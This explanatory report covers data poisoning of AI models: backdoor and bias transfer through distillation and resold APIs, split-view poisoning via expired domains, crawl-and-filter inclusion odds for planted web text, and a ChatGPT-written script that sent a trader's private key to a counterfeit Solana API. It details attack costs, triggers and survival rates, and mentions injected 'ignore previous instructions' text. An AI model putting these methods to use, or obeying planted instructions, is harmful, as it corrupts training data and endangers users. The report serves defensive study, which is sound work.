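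Backdoors can pass through unrelated data too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student model with the same base on lists of numbers from the teacher. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. But it learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step, which carry more information than the text of an answer.

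The effect is also easily lost. After Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model under its standard opening instruction, it named wolves as its favourite animal in about 50% of answers. When tested without that instruction, it did so in 13%, not far above the original 9%. They saw no effect when they trained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, which needs less computation because it trains only a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues found some transfer with full training, so the effect isn't limited to LoRA.

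Model substitution can lead customers to train a model unknowingly on answers from another model with the same base. This can put at risk even a developer who thinks they are distilling Claude into a Qwen model, which might seem safe because the two have different bases. One of the services that Zhang and colleagues tested claimed to sell GPT-4o-mini but returned answers resembling Qwen2.5-7B's. Anyone who used those answers to train Qwen2.5-7B may have been training it on its own base model's output. Such answers could carry an attacker's trait only if the reseller had altered or secretly instructed the Qwen model.

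### Can a customer filter the answers?

Filtering for suspicious words can't remove a trait carried by lists of numbers, because the lists contain no such words. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) states that any data from a teacher with a trait will carry that trait. Nief and colleagues' failed transfers suggest that this claim is too strong, but a dataset that looks clean may still come from a teacher with an unwanted trait.

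A model can pass a bias to an unrelated model through ordinary sentences, even after filtering. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a Gemma model to favour a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to everyday requests. They removed every answer with a detectable reference to the subject and trained other models on the rest. With Reagan as the subject, the attack succeeded on 96% of test questions for Qwen3-14B but only 6% for Gemma-4-12B. Models trained on clean answers scored zero.

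Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. These included having another model rewrite every answer, and using a filtering model that knew exactly how the attack worked and what its subject was. The remaining text may still have contained faint hints in its tone or word choice, so the attack doesn't necessarily work by the same process as the one that works through number lists.

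Mixing in clean data helped more, but a customer who buys every answer from one reseller has no clean answers to mix in. A dataset with 2,000 slanted answers out of 5,000 had about the same effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so the proportion of slanted answers mattered rather than the number. For the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, the number mattered most.

The customer has the advantage of choosing the questions. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) found that most existing backdoors don't pass from teacher to student, because their trigger words rarely appear in the material used for distillation. However, the researchers built one that did, using a combination of common words as its trigger.

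### Cheap substitution and deliberate poisoning

A reseller that substitutes a cheaper model saves money on every request. This makes the customer's training data worse, but the mistakes are those of a weaker model and don't serve anyone's purpose. A poisoner would have to hide a chosen bias or trigger among answers good enough for the customer to keep. As with parked domains, quick profit is a much more likely motive than poisoning.

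None of the three substitution audits reports a reseller that altered answers to poison its customers' training data, but their methods would probably miss one. A genuine model with a hidden instruction to favour a politician could pass a fingerprint check, answer factual questions correctly and insert no suspicious code. The audits also weren't designed to find look-alike domains. Customers of a transfer station usually know that they aren't dealing with the model's maker, but a look-alike of the official API address could hide the reseller entirely.

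Model makers may also want to corrupt answers, to deter unauthorised distillation. *DistillGuard* (2026) evaluates a defence in which the provider replaces 5%, 15% or 30% of answers with plausible wrong ones. Honest customers would receive the wrong answers too, which is a serious drawback. Anthropic is developing measures to make Claude's outputs less useful for unauthorised distillation without affecting legitimate customers, but it doesn't say how they will work. If a provider did replace some answers with wrong ones, a reseller could pass on corrupted training data even if it forwarded every answer unchanged.

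The operator of a counterfeit live data feed, such as a stream of market prices, would have similar control over any records that customers saved for training. Attackers have imitated live services, as in the case of the fake Solana service, but corrupting a customer's training records would go beyond imitation.

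## How does buying a domain alter a dataset that is only a list of links?

Some image datasets contain only web addresses with captions or labels, so users must download the images from the original websites. Whoever controls one of those websites on the day of the download decides what the user receives from it.

### Why dataset makers publish links

The largest image datasets are too big to distribute easily. LAION-5B lists five billion image addresses with captions, and the images themselves would fill several hundred terabytes. Copyright and privacy are also reasons not to distribute copies. Incidents1M, a collection of photographs of disasters and accidents, comes as a file of addresses and labels because of copyright and bandwidth limits, according to *Theia* (2026).

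*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the makers of CommonPool assembled one of the largest of these lists. They took image addresses from an archive of web pages, along with the short descriptions that websites attach to images for people who can't see them. They downloaded 16.8 billion images, filtered out sexual and toxic material, removed duplicates, and published the remaining 12.8 billion entries as a table in April 2023. Users run a program that downloads the images again from their addresses. The makers therefore filtered the images as they were before publication, not the ones a user downloads today.

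### From an expired domain to a changed image

Suppose a dataset includes a photograph from a birdwatching club's website.

1. In 2021 the dataset's maker downloads the photograph and records its address with the caption "robin on a fence".
2. In 2023 the club stops paying for its domain, and the name becomes free.
3. In 2024 a stranger registers the domain and puts a different picture at the same address.
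4. In 2025 a developer downloads the dataset and receives the stranger's picture, labelled "robin on a fence".

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) introduced this attack and called it split-view poisoning because the dataset's maker and its later users see different content at the same address. The attacker can't edit the captions or add addresses to the list. But they don't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because every download includes the new picture for as long as they keep the domain.

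An expired domain keeps its genuine name when someone else buys it, so checking the spelling doesn't help as it might with a look-alike. The browser's padlock doesn't help either, since Carlini and colleagues easily got valid certificates for the expired domains they bought.

### What does part of a dataset cost?

The researchers studied ten datasets, three older ones of faces and seven of captioned images. They looked up every domain in each dataset from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups reported that the name didn't exist, which ruled out most temporary faults. An expired domain was "buyable" if at least one registrar was offering it in August. They left out names that speculators already owned, because buying those is often slow and expensive.

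An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 of its 400 million images, for $60 a year. The price is low because registrars charge by the domain, regardless of how many of the listed images it hosts. A sensible attacker would therefore rank the domains by cost per image, as in this invented example.

| Domain | Listed images | Price | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000 | $40 | 0.13 cents |
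| B | 10,000 | $15 | 0.15 cents |
| C | 60,000 | $600 | 1 cent |
| D | 20 | $10 | 50 cents |

For $60, the attacker buys domains A and B and controls 40,000 images. D has the lowest price of any domain but costs the most per image. Adding C would multiply the total cost by about 12 but the number of images by only 2.5, so the cost per image rises quickly once the best-value domains are gone.

A larger budget would have bought between 0.02% and 0.79% of each dataset, but versions of the paper differ on the size of that budget. One lists $10,000. The 2024 revision lists $1,000, but its table shows a lower range for that amount, 0.01% to 0.61%, so the higher range probably belongs to $10,000. Even the lower range reaches the 0.01% that earlier poisoning experiments often needed.

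Older datasets are easier targets because more of their domains have expired, but a new one can be vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, 0.15% of its images were already on expired domains that would cost less than $10,000 in total to buy. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the domains they collected early on to expire.

Much of a typical list is out of an attacker's reach. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) reports that 50 domains supplied about 45% of the images in two samples of CommonPool. Large hosts such as Pinterest are unlikely to let their domains expire, so an attacker would have to look for expired domains among smaller sites.

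### Do fixed captions protect the model?

An attacker who can't write captions can still choose which existing ones to use. Carlini and colleagues tested this by training a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, on LAION-400M. They replaced the images only in their own copy of the dataset, so nobody else received the poisoned images.

For each of ten objects, such as an apple, researchers found 1,000 captions that mentioned the object and whose images were on cheap expired domains. They replaced those images with copies of one unrelated picture. The model trained on the altered data learned to connect the picture with the object's name for 60% of the objects. In a second test, the researchers put harmless pictures under captions that the dataset had marked as unsafe. The safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which relies on CLIP, then wrongly flagged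 90% of those pictures.

Each target needed 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in text models were also a very small fraction of the training data. The $60 price is a poor guide to the cost of a particular attack, because the attacker needs images with suitable captions, not just any 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues allowed up to $1,000 for the domains in each test. They trained only one model, and each attack made it misjudge one chosen picture, a much narrower effect than a general bias.

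### How often do people download the images?

Buying a domain can alter a dataset only if people are still downloading its images. To check whether they were, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, the three with the most images and three chosen at random. For six months from August 2022, they recorded every request but answered each image request with an error, so no false image entered a dataset.

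The domains received about 15 million requests a month, many from search engines and other programs unrelated to the datasets. The researchers counted an IP address as a dataset download only if it fetched at least 90% of the images that the dataset listed on their domains, including at least one from each domain, and if at least half of its requests to their domains were for those images. For Conceptual Captions 3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, these conditions reduced the count from 2,401 addresses to 64.

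Even the least popular dataset had at least three downloads a month, and the ten together had more than 800 over the six months. The true number may be higher, because the method doesn't count people who spread a download over several IP addresses or downloaded only part of a list. The billion-image datasets had fewer complete downloads than some smaller ones, mainly because people usually download subsets of them.

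The order of the requests is also good evidence that these were real downloads. Most users of Conceptual 12M, a larger dataset of the same kind, requested the images in the order of the published list. That order is random, so an ordinary web crawler is very unlikely to have followed it by chance.

### Has anyone exploited an expired dataset domain?

Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. They had the original files for Conceptual Captions 3M, so they could compare them directly with the current ones. Among domains with more than ten images, they found only one that clearly fit. Its new owner, a domain speculator, answered every image request with an advertisement.

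Anyone who downloaded the dataset after that would have received copies of the advertisement under the old captions. Such mismatched pairs are bad training data, but there is no sign that the speculator knew or cared about the dataset. A stricter comparison found two more domains, but their registrations had lapsed temporarily and their owners were the same as before.

For LAION-400M, the researchers found that 183 million images had changed by August 2022. They checked a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none appeared malicious. This is reasonable evidence against a large attack before August 2022, but weaker evidence against a small one, since 4.2 million domains had at least one changed image and a poisoner might need to alter only 1,000 images.

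Criminals already exploit expired domains, usually for fraud and malware. In *Echoes of the Past*, Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues (2026) built a system to detect malicious domains that attackers had re-registered and that still received visits from people who trusted the previous owner. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers in AI models, however attackers might plant them, were "not currently being seen in the wild".

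The best-documented attempt to use the same weakness came from people trying to protect images. In October 2023 Spawning, a company founded by the artists Mat Dryhurst and Holly Herndon, launched Kudurru, a network that could block programs collecting images for AI training and, if necessary, send them poisoned data. HOLO's *Mat Dryhurst Resurfaces Prescient Data Defence Network* (2025) quotes Dryhurst as saying that it "shut down global AI image training" for two half-hour periods. That is surely an exaggeration, since blocking downloads doesn't stop anyone from training on images they already have. HOLO doesn't report that Kudurru poisoned any model or used expired domains.

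### Publishing a hash for every image

Carlini and colleagues proposed a simple defence. When the dataset's maker first downloads an image, the maker calculates its cryptographic hash and publishes the hash beside the image's address. The user's software hashes whatever it receives and discards the file if the two hashes differ. An attacker who buys the domain can then remove the image from the dataset but can't replace it.

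A hash check works only if the dataset's maker calculated the hash before the attack. Nobody seems to have saved the original files of LAION-400M, so its hashes presumably come from a later download. A check against them would detect changes made after that download, but a picture that had already changed would pass.

The larger problem is that resizing, cropping or recompressing an image changes its cryptographic hash, even if a person would see no difference. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues downloaded Conceptual Captions 3M again and compared it with a copy from 2018. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash, so checking hashes would discard the other 1.8 million available images. If an attacker controlled 0.01% of the original list, or 330 images, the check would discard more than 5,000 other images for every poisoned one.

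A perceptual hash, which stays roughly the same when an image changes slightly, would keep many more images. COYO-700M includes one. But an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original, so the hash mainly protects against accidental changes.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets added cryptographic hashes. The six were Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to check the hashes to img2dataset, the program that probably made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

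Even when a dataset has published hashes, download programs may not check them. Two of the face datasets already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset verified them. The makers of LAION-400M kept the check optional because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. At least three new datasets without hashes appeared after Carlini's team first published its warning.

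Hashes for individual links would not stop a related attack on Wikipedia. An attacker can make a false edit just before the site takes one of its regular snapshots, and the edit stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles this way if Wikipedia did nothing else to stop them.

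### Is the weakness still there?

Many people still use link lists. Hong and colleagues report 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and related datasets from Hugging Face, half a million of them in October 2024. These are downloads of the tables, and many users may never have fetched the images. CommonPool's table includes a hash for each image, but the hash protects only people whose software checks it.

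*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a recent download from DataComp, the project that published CommonPool, in which a download program tried about 372 million addresses and received a file from 76.1% of them. After discarding files that were damaged, too small or otherwise unsuitable, the program had a usable image from 39.6% of the addresses. An attacker could not take over all the failed addresses by buying domains, because a link can also fail when a site deletes an image or blocks the program.

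Software that handles dead links well can still accept a poisoned one. The program in *Theia* collected 100,000 images from Incidents1M, replaced each permanently dead link with another from the remaining 1.7 million, and checked that each file had arrived complete. These steps guard against broken files, but if an attacker registered an expired domain and served an intact image from it, the program would accept the image instead of replacing the link.

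Some dataset makers avoid the problem by storing the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) could do this because it uses images understood to be free of copyright. Most images on the web are not, so this approach can't easily replace lists with billions of links.

*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, describes split-view poisoning as a viable threat even from attackers with few resources. It recommends attaching a hash to every item, checking it at download, and having the dataset's maker revisit the links regularly to look for changes. Its prices of $60 and roughly $1,000 repeat the 2022 estimates, so they don't show what an attack would cost now. Domains continue to expire, which should make an old list cheaper to poison, but speculators may have bought some of the best-value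 ones.

### When a domain controls software packages

Buying an expired domain can also give the new owner the right to publish software. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem on Maven Central, the main public collection of Java libraries. Someone who owns example.com can claim the namespace com.example by adding a record to the domain's settings. Maven Central checks the record once and does not check again when the domain changes hands.

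If the domain expires, a stranger can register it, add a new record and ask for the namespace. The researchers call this linked-resource takeover. The stranger can't alter the packages already published there, but can add a malicious new version. Programs that automatically install the latest version would then accept it as a normal update. This resembles the reuse of abandoned account names on Hugging Face, except that the attacker gains access by buying a domain.

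By spring 2026 the domain registration behind 15.2% of the namespaces had ended after the owner claimed them.

| Maven Central namespaces | Number |
|---|---|
| All those based on a domain | 31,853 |
| Original domain registration has ended | 4,842 |
| Date of the end is known | 4,053 |
| New versions appeared after that date | 547 |
| Someone also registered the domain again | 290 |
| New versions appeared after the new registration | 214 |

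Many of the 214 namespaces may still have been run by their original publishers, who keep their Maven accounts when they lose their domains. The researchers also had to infer changes of ownership, partly from gaps of at least 80 days in a domain's records, because an expired domain usually takes about that long to disappear. An owner who forgot to renew a domain and bought it back months later could be mistaken for a new owner. Confirming that any of the namespaces was taken over would require comparing the packages' contents and their publishers' digital signatures.

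Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, manually reviews requests to take over existing namespaces. In January 2024 it also announced that it had disabled accounts associated with expired domains. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues still found new versions from as recently as 2026 in namespaces whose original registrations had ended, so the measure may have missed some accounts.

The immediate danger from such a takeover is malware, not poisoned data, and the study doesn't report how many of the packages are AI libraries. Its main recommendation is to check who controls the domain each time someone relies on the link. One method of connecting domains to cryptocurrency wallets already does this, and an outdated connection usually stops working within minutes. Maven Central could make the same check whenever someone publishes a new version, without removing old packages that other software depends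 on.

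## Can text from a look-alike site reach a web-scale training corpus?

A look-alike site could poison a language model if its text ended up among the billions of web pages that companies use for pretraining, even if nobody downloaded a dataset from the site. An image dataset's published list can direct downloaders to an expired domain, but no such list points to a new look-alike. A crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, has to find the site, and its pages then have to pass a series of filters. The inclusion probability is the chance that text placed on a web page ends up in the finished training corpus.

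Many training corpora start from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes about two billion web pages a month. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation finding that at least 64% of 47 large language models released between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of this archive. Developers also use other crawls; *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a collection of 245 billion raw pages from outside providers and a selected part of Common Crawl.

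### How does the crawler choose new domains?

The crawler finds addresses in links on public pages and in sitemaps, the lists of pages that websites publish for search engines, so registering a domain isn't enough to put it in the archive. Nagel (2023), one of the organisation's engineers, describes a typical crawl in the slides *Common Crawl*. It drew about 4 billion addresses from the previous crawl's links, 4 billion from sitemaps and 1.5 billion from a quick preliminary crawl. The crawler then tried to fetch 4 billion pages and succeeded with 3 billion.

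The number of pages it samples from a domain depends on the domain's harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely the rest of the web links to it. If *d*(*u*, *v*) is the smallest number of links that lead from domain *u* to domain *v*, the score of *v* is

*H*(*v*) = Σ 1/*d*(*u*, *v*), summed over all other domains *u*.

Suppose 1,000 domains link directly to a popular site and another 100,000 are two links away. The site's score is 1,000 + 100,000/2, or 51,000. If the site links to a new domain, that domain scores 1 + 1,000/2 + 100,000/3, or about 33,800. If the new domain's only links come instead from 50 new domains that nobody else links to, it scores 50. This is why Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* calls the measure harder to manipulate with artificial links than PageRank, the better-known alternative.

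In 2022 the crawler could take up to 35 million addresses from a top domain but only 1,000 from a domain new to it. Nagel, replying to a question from Allison in *URL seeds?* (2024), wrote that the approach had not changed except for minor adjustments to weights and thresholds.

In October 2017, Common Crawl collected 56 million pages, 1.5% of that month's crawl, from a cluster of 70,000 spam domains. It responded by limiting the number of subdomains it visits and blocking the worst clusters.

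Some look-alike domains may have incoming links from their first day, which a crawler could follow. *We analysed the entire web and found a cybersecurity threat*, published in The Conversation, reports more than 572,000 unregistered domains that existing websites already linked to by mistake. The researchers bought 51 of them, and 88% of those received more traffic than similar new domains without such links.

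Nobody has measured the chance that Common Crawl visits a new look-alike domain. Common Crawl reports that its February 2026 crawl captured pages from 37.1 million registered domains. The link graph for that crawl and the two before it contained 134.2 million, so most domains in the graph were missing from the February crawl. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) modelled the crawls from 2020 to 2025 as a stable core of about 40% of domains and a remainder that appears intermittently. A new look-alike would probably start in the remainder.

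Even domains that the crawler has visited before are often missing from later crawls. Common Crawl searched three crawls from 2026 for 19,001 Arabic-language domains originally taken from its archives and found only 46% of them.

### What do the filters remove?

The archive stores each page as HTML. Developers extract the readable text and try to discard menus, footers and other surrounding material. They also remove pages that come from blocked addresses, are in unwanted languages or contain text that appears to be of poor quality, though not always in that order.

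Address blocklists remove very few pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports dropping pages whose addresses contained terms from public blocklists, which cut the pool by about 1%. Together, the blocklists and simple rules about length, repetition and similar features removed 76% of the pages, and the rules accounted for most of that. A list of banned words is unlikely to catch a misspelt AI company name, but some lists name particular sites. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-language model for phones, reports using a list with categories for malware and phishing.

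Such a list can help only after somebody has reported the site. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) examined domains that at least five security scanners had flagged. Among those that attackers appeared to have registered themselves, scanners detected about 30% within a week of registration, but the median delay was 60 days. A monthly crawl could easily visit a site before scanners detect it, though a developer who applies an up-to-date list months later would still remove it. However, a site that publishes false text without malware or a password-stealing form gives these scanners little to detect.

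Language filters estimate the chance that a page is in the wanted language, and quality filters score how closely it resembles good writing, but neither checks whether the text is true. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested code from Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed bad material to crawlers. About two thirds of the samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public set of filters for code, compared with 95.0% of real code.

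### Why may a copied site count as a duplicate?

The easiest way to make a convincing look-alike is to copy the genuine site, but developers remove duplicates because repeated text wastes training time. They can find exact copies by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are the same for identical text. To find near copies, many developers use MinHash, a method that estimates how many short word sequences two pages share.

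If an attacker copies a 1,000-word page and replaces one 20-word sentence with another of the same length, the change affects 24 of the original's 996 sequences of five consecutive words. The two pages still share 972 of their 1,020 different sequences (assuming none repeats), so their similarity is 972/1,020, or 95%. MinHash repeatedly numbers the sequences at random and each time keeps the lowest number from each page. The chance that two pages have the same lowest number equals their similarity, so these two would match about 95 times in 100. A program can compare these short lists of numbers much faster than the full texts.

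Developers typically keep one page from each group of near-duplicates. If they keep the genuine page, the attacker's sentence is removed with the copy. But comparing the pages doesn't show which one is genuine, so they could keep the copy instead.

Deduplication may also never compare the genuine page with its copy. In *From Data to Device*, the developers removed duplicates separately within each crawl. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that seldom change, which leaves more time for new ones. The genuine page might therefore be absent from the crawl that first captures its copy.

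### Measuring the inclusion probability of a comment

In July 2026 Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, followed hostile text through the whole process. Their attacker owns no website and posts comments on other people's pages. They calculate

*P*(included) = *P*(injectable) × *P*(captured) × *P*(not filtered).

*P*(injectable) is the chance that the attacker can place text on a page. *P*(captured) is the chance that the text survives crawling and extraction, and *P*(not filtered) is the chance that the page then passes the filters.

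To avoid harming real websites, the researchers worked on copies of pages from a December 2025 crawl. They replaced comments with questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the extraction software and filters used for Dolma 3, Olmo 3's corpus.

| Condition | Share that met it |
|---|---|
| The page had comments | 3.4% of 181,857 pages |
| The comment survived text extraction | 71.9% |
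| The page passed the blocklist, length and repetition filters | 28.8% |
| The page then passed the English filter | 40.4% |
| The page then passed the quality filter | 47.1% |

The last three percentages multiply to 5.5%, so the inclusion probability is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their experiment with 250 poisoned documents. An attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages to get that many into the corpus at this rate.

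To reach 0.13% of Common Crawl, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has comments, which is more than 70 million pages in a single crawl. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 (0.067% of documents), but this comparison makes the attack sound easier than it is.

The true figure for most attackers is probably lower. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only about 23% of pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. They also couldn't see server-side defences against automated posting. The hostile comments did not noticeably hurt a page's chances of passing the filters, since 7.2% of extracted pages passed with their original comments and 5.5% passed with the hostile ones. Having a language model repeatedly revise the comments using feedback from the filters did not significantly improve survival.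 The filters assess a whole page, and a 37-word comment is usually a small part of it.

Advertisements, which bring many human visitors to counterfeit AI sites, failed as a route into the corpus. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl doesn't run them. The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a program that runs scripts. Three quarters of the slots held separate embedded pages whose text the program could not read as part of the main page. Some other slots contained readable text, but none from an advertiser.

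### An estimate for a site the attacker owns

The owner of a look-alike site can write anything on it, so *P*(injectable) becomes 1. If the other two terms stay the same, the product is 1 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. At that rate, the crawler would have to fetch about 6,300 of the attacker's pages for 250 documents to survive. Fetching that many in one crawl would require at least seven new domains under the 2022 limit of 1,000 addresses for each unseen domain.

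The 4% applies only to pages the crawler has fetched. For illustration, if it fetched one page in ten, the attacker would have to publish 63,000 pages.

The borrowed terms may not fit either, because they come from comments on ordinary sites. Extraction software is designed to keep a page's main text, so it would probably remove less of an attacker's article than of a comment. The English filter removed many pages because they were in other languages, a loss that an English-only site would avoid. But a new site that copies its pages could lose more of them as duplicates than the sites in the experiment, where removing duplicates made no difference.

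Zhang and colleagues studied "tarpits", sites that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. When they ran text from these sites through publicly available filters, 16.4% of it survived.

| Basis of the estimate | Pages that survive | Crawled pages needed for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Graf and colleagues' terms | 4.0% | 6,300 |
| The same, if every page passes the English filter | 9.8% | 2,600 |
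| Zhang and colleagues' rate for tarpit text | 16.4% | 1,500 |

The tarpit rate comes from generated pages rather than comments on ordinary sites, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. But even 1,500 pages is more than the crawler's 2022 limit for a single domain it hadn't seen before.

Hostile text from owner-controlled sites has already reached a web-scale training corpus. Zhang and colleagues found 564 different documents from three anti-AI sites in Common Crawl, and one maze page in FineWeb, a public corpus that Hugging Face built from Common Crawl. FineWeb may not include all the crawls that captured the other documents, so these counts don't give a survival rate. People had discussed the sites on Reddit, which probably made them easier to find than an unknown look-alike.

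*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found 12,075 instructions aimed at AI systems, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, in about half of the October 2025 crawl. The sites' own operators had placed 80.6% of them. More than half of the operators' instructions were in the headers that a server sends with a page, which text extraction would discard. Finding text in the crawl archive is therefore much weaker evidence that a model would be trained on it than finding it in a training corpus.

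None of these sites needed a name that resembled another site's. Crawlers rank domains by their links, and filtering is mostly based on text, so a look-alike name gives an attacker little advantage in reaching a corpus beyond any links it gains when people misspell the real site's address.

### Which poison survives rewriting?

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters. They inserted four kinds of poison and asked GPT-4o-mini to rephrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

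| Poison | What had to survive | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| The same harmful answers | Harmful content | 70.0% |
| Claims that one company is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removes strange strings but keeps statements written in ordinary language. This weakens the estimate of 6,300 pages, because Souly and colleagues used their 250 documents to train a model to produce gibberish after a trigger. If a developer trained only on rewritten pages and 1.2% of the gibberish survived, the attacker would need more than 500,000 crawled pages. A false claim would usually survive rewriting, but there is no evidence that 250 documents are enough to make a model treat it as true.

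### Do such comments change a trained model?

Graf and colleagues also trained models on false preferences, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They trained models of five sizes (65 million to 1.3 billion weights) from scratch, on text that was 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% poison. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a new statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped.

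Models trained without poison preferred the attacker's choice 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the highest dose of poison added to that rate, before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to answer requests. The tuning data contained no poison.

| Model size (weights) | Increase before tuning | Increase after tuning | Share of effect retained |
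|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The poison affected all the untuned models about equally, but the larger ones lost more of the effect during tuning. The test used only 20 new statements for each of three pairs of companies, so the small increases in the last two rows are uncertain. The decline also depends on the dose. At 0.001%, the largest model retained about 21% of the effect.

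At that lowest dose, the increase before tuning grew with model size, from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. Larger models aren't necessarily more susceptible, because Graf and colleagues trained them on proportionally more text. The same percentage of poison therefore came to about 26,000 tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. With 260,000 tokens of poison, the smallest model's increase rose to 9.5 points. As in Souly and colleagues' experiment, the amount of poison may matter more than its percentage.

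If a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, 520,000 tokens is roughly 10,000 comments. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try more than 7 million pages to get that many comments into a corpus, and tuning would then remove most of the effect. An attacker who owns the site could put much more text on each page, although the experiment didn't test long articles.

The researchers wrote most of this poison as a conversation with "User" and "Assistant" labels, which a developer could easily filter out. The claims affected untuned models almost as strongly without labels, but after tuning, the unlabelled version had no measurable effect on the two largest models.

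## Have models learned counterfeit addresses from the web?

If a scam page passes an AI developer's filters, a model trained on it might later give the page's address to a programmer. Several security researchers say this has already happened. Their best-known example is a theft in November 2024, in which ChatGPT wrote code that sent a trader's cryptocurrency wallet key to a counterfeit service.

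### The counterfeit Solana API

Solana is a blockchain, a shared record of cryptocurrency transactions, and pump.fun is a popular site for trading tokens on it. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scam2Prompt* that pump.fun has no official API for trading, so outsiders offer their own, some of which are scams. One attacker set up a counterfeit API at solanaapis[.]com, a look-alike domain that adds a word to Solana's name. The attacker posted documentation for the API on GitHub, the blogging site Medium, the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and Postman, a site where programmers share and test APIs.

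The trader asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a particular token. ChatGPT first wrote one for the wrong blockchain, then a general one for Solana that used a legitimate library. When the trader said the script had to buy through pump.fun, ChatGPT wrote code that sent a request to solanaapis[.]com. The request included the wallet's private key, a secret number that gives complete control of the wallet. A legitimate service never asks for this key. The user's computer signs each transaction with it and sends only the signature, which others can check without knowing the key.

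The code didn't run at first, and the trader debugged it with ChatGPT over several rounds. Within 30 minutes of the first successful run, the attacker had emptied the wallet of about $2,500. In *I never expected that AI stole my wallet*, Azuma (2024) reports that another wallet, probably the attacker's main one, had collected more than $100,000, so there were probably other victims.

According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, GitHub quickly removed a fraudulent repository after the trader reported it, but the scam continued. Someone registered the same domain name with a different ending on 23 November 2024, two days after the trader made the theft public, according to the registration record in Gridinsoft's *Solanaapis[.]net Suspicious Website* (2025). By August 2025 the attacker had moved the service to that domain.

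Rashid reports that the counterfeit API also ran at a second address, api.primeapis[.]com, and that dozens of GitHub repositories promoted it. Several fake GitHub accounts shared a project called Moonshot-Volume-Bot, which contained the malicious address. The accounts had biographies, profile pictures, linked social media and a believable coding history. At least five victims copied the code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs that their owners had used AI coding tools such as Cursor. Each copy gives crawlers another page containing the address, on an account that the attacker doesn't control.

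Rashid believes the attacker designed the accounts to get into AI training data. That is possible, but believable accounts and helpful tutorials would also deceive human programmers and attract search engines, so the campaign's design doesn't show which audience the attacker had in mind.

### Had ChatGPT memorised the address?

The dates make it very unlikely that contaminated training data led to the theft, although Azuma and heise online both gave that explanation. Yu Xian, the founder of the blockchain-security company SlowMist, called the theft an "AI poisoning" attack.

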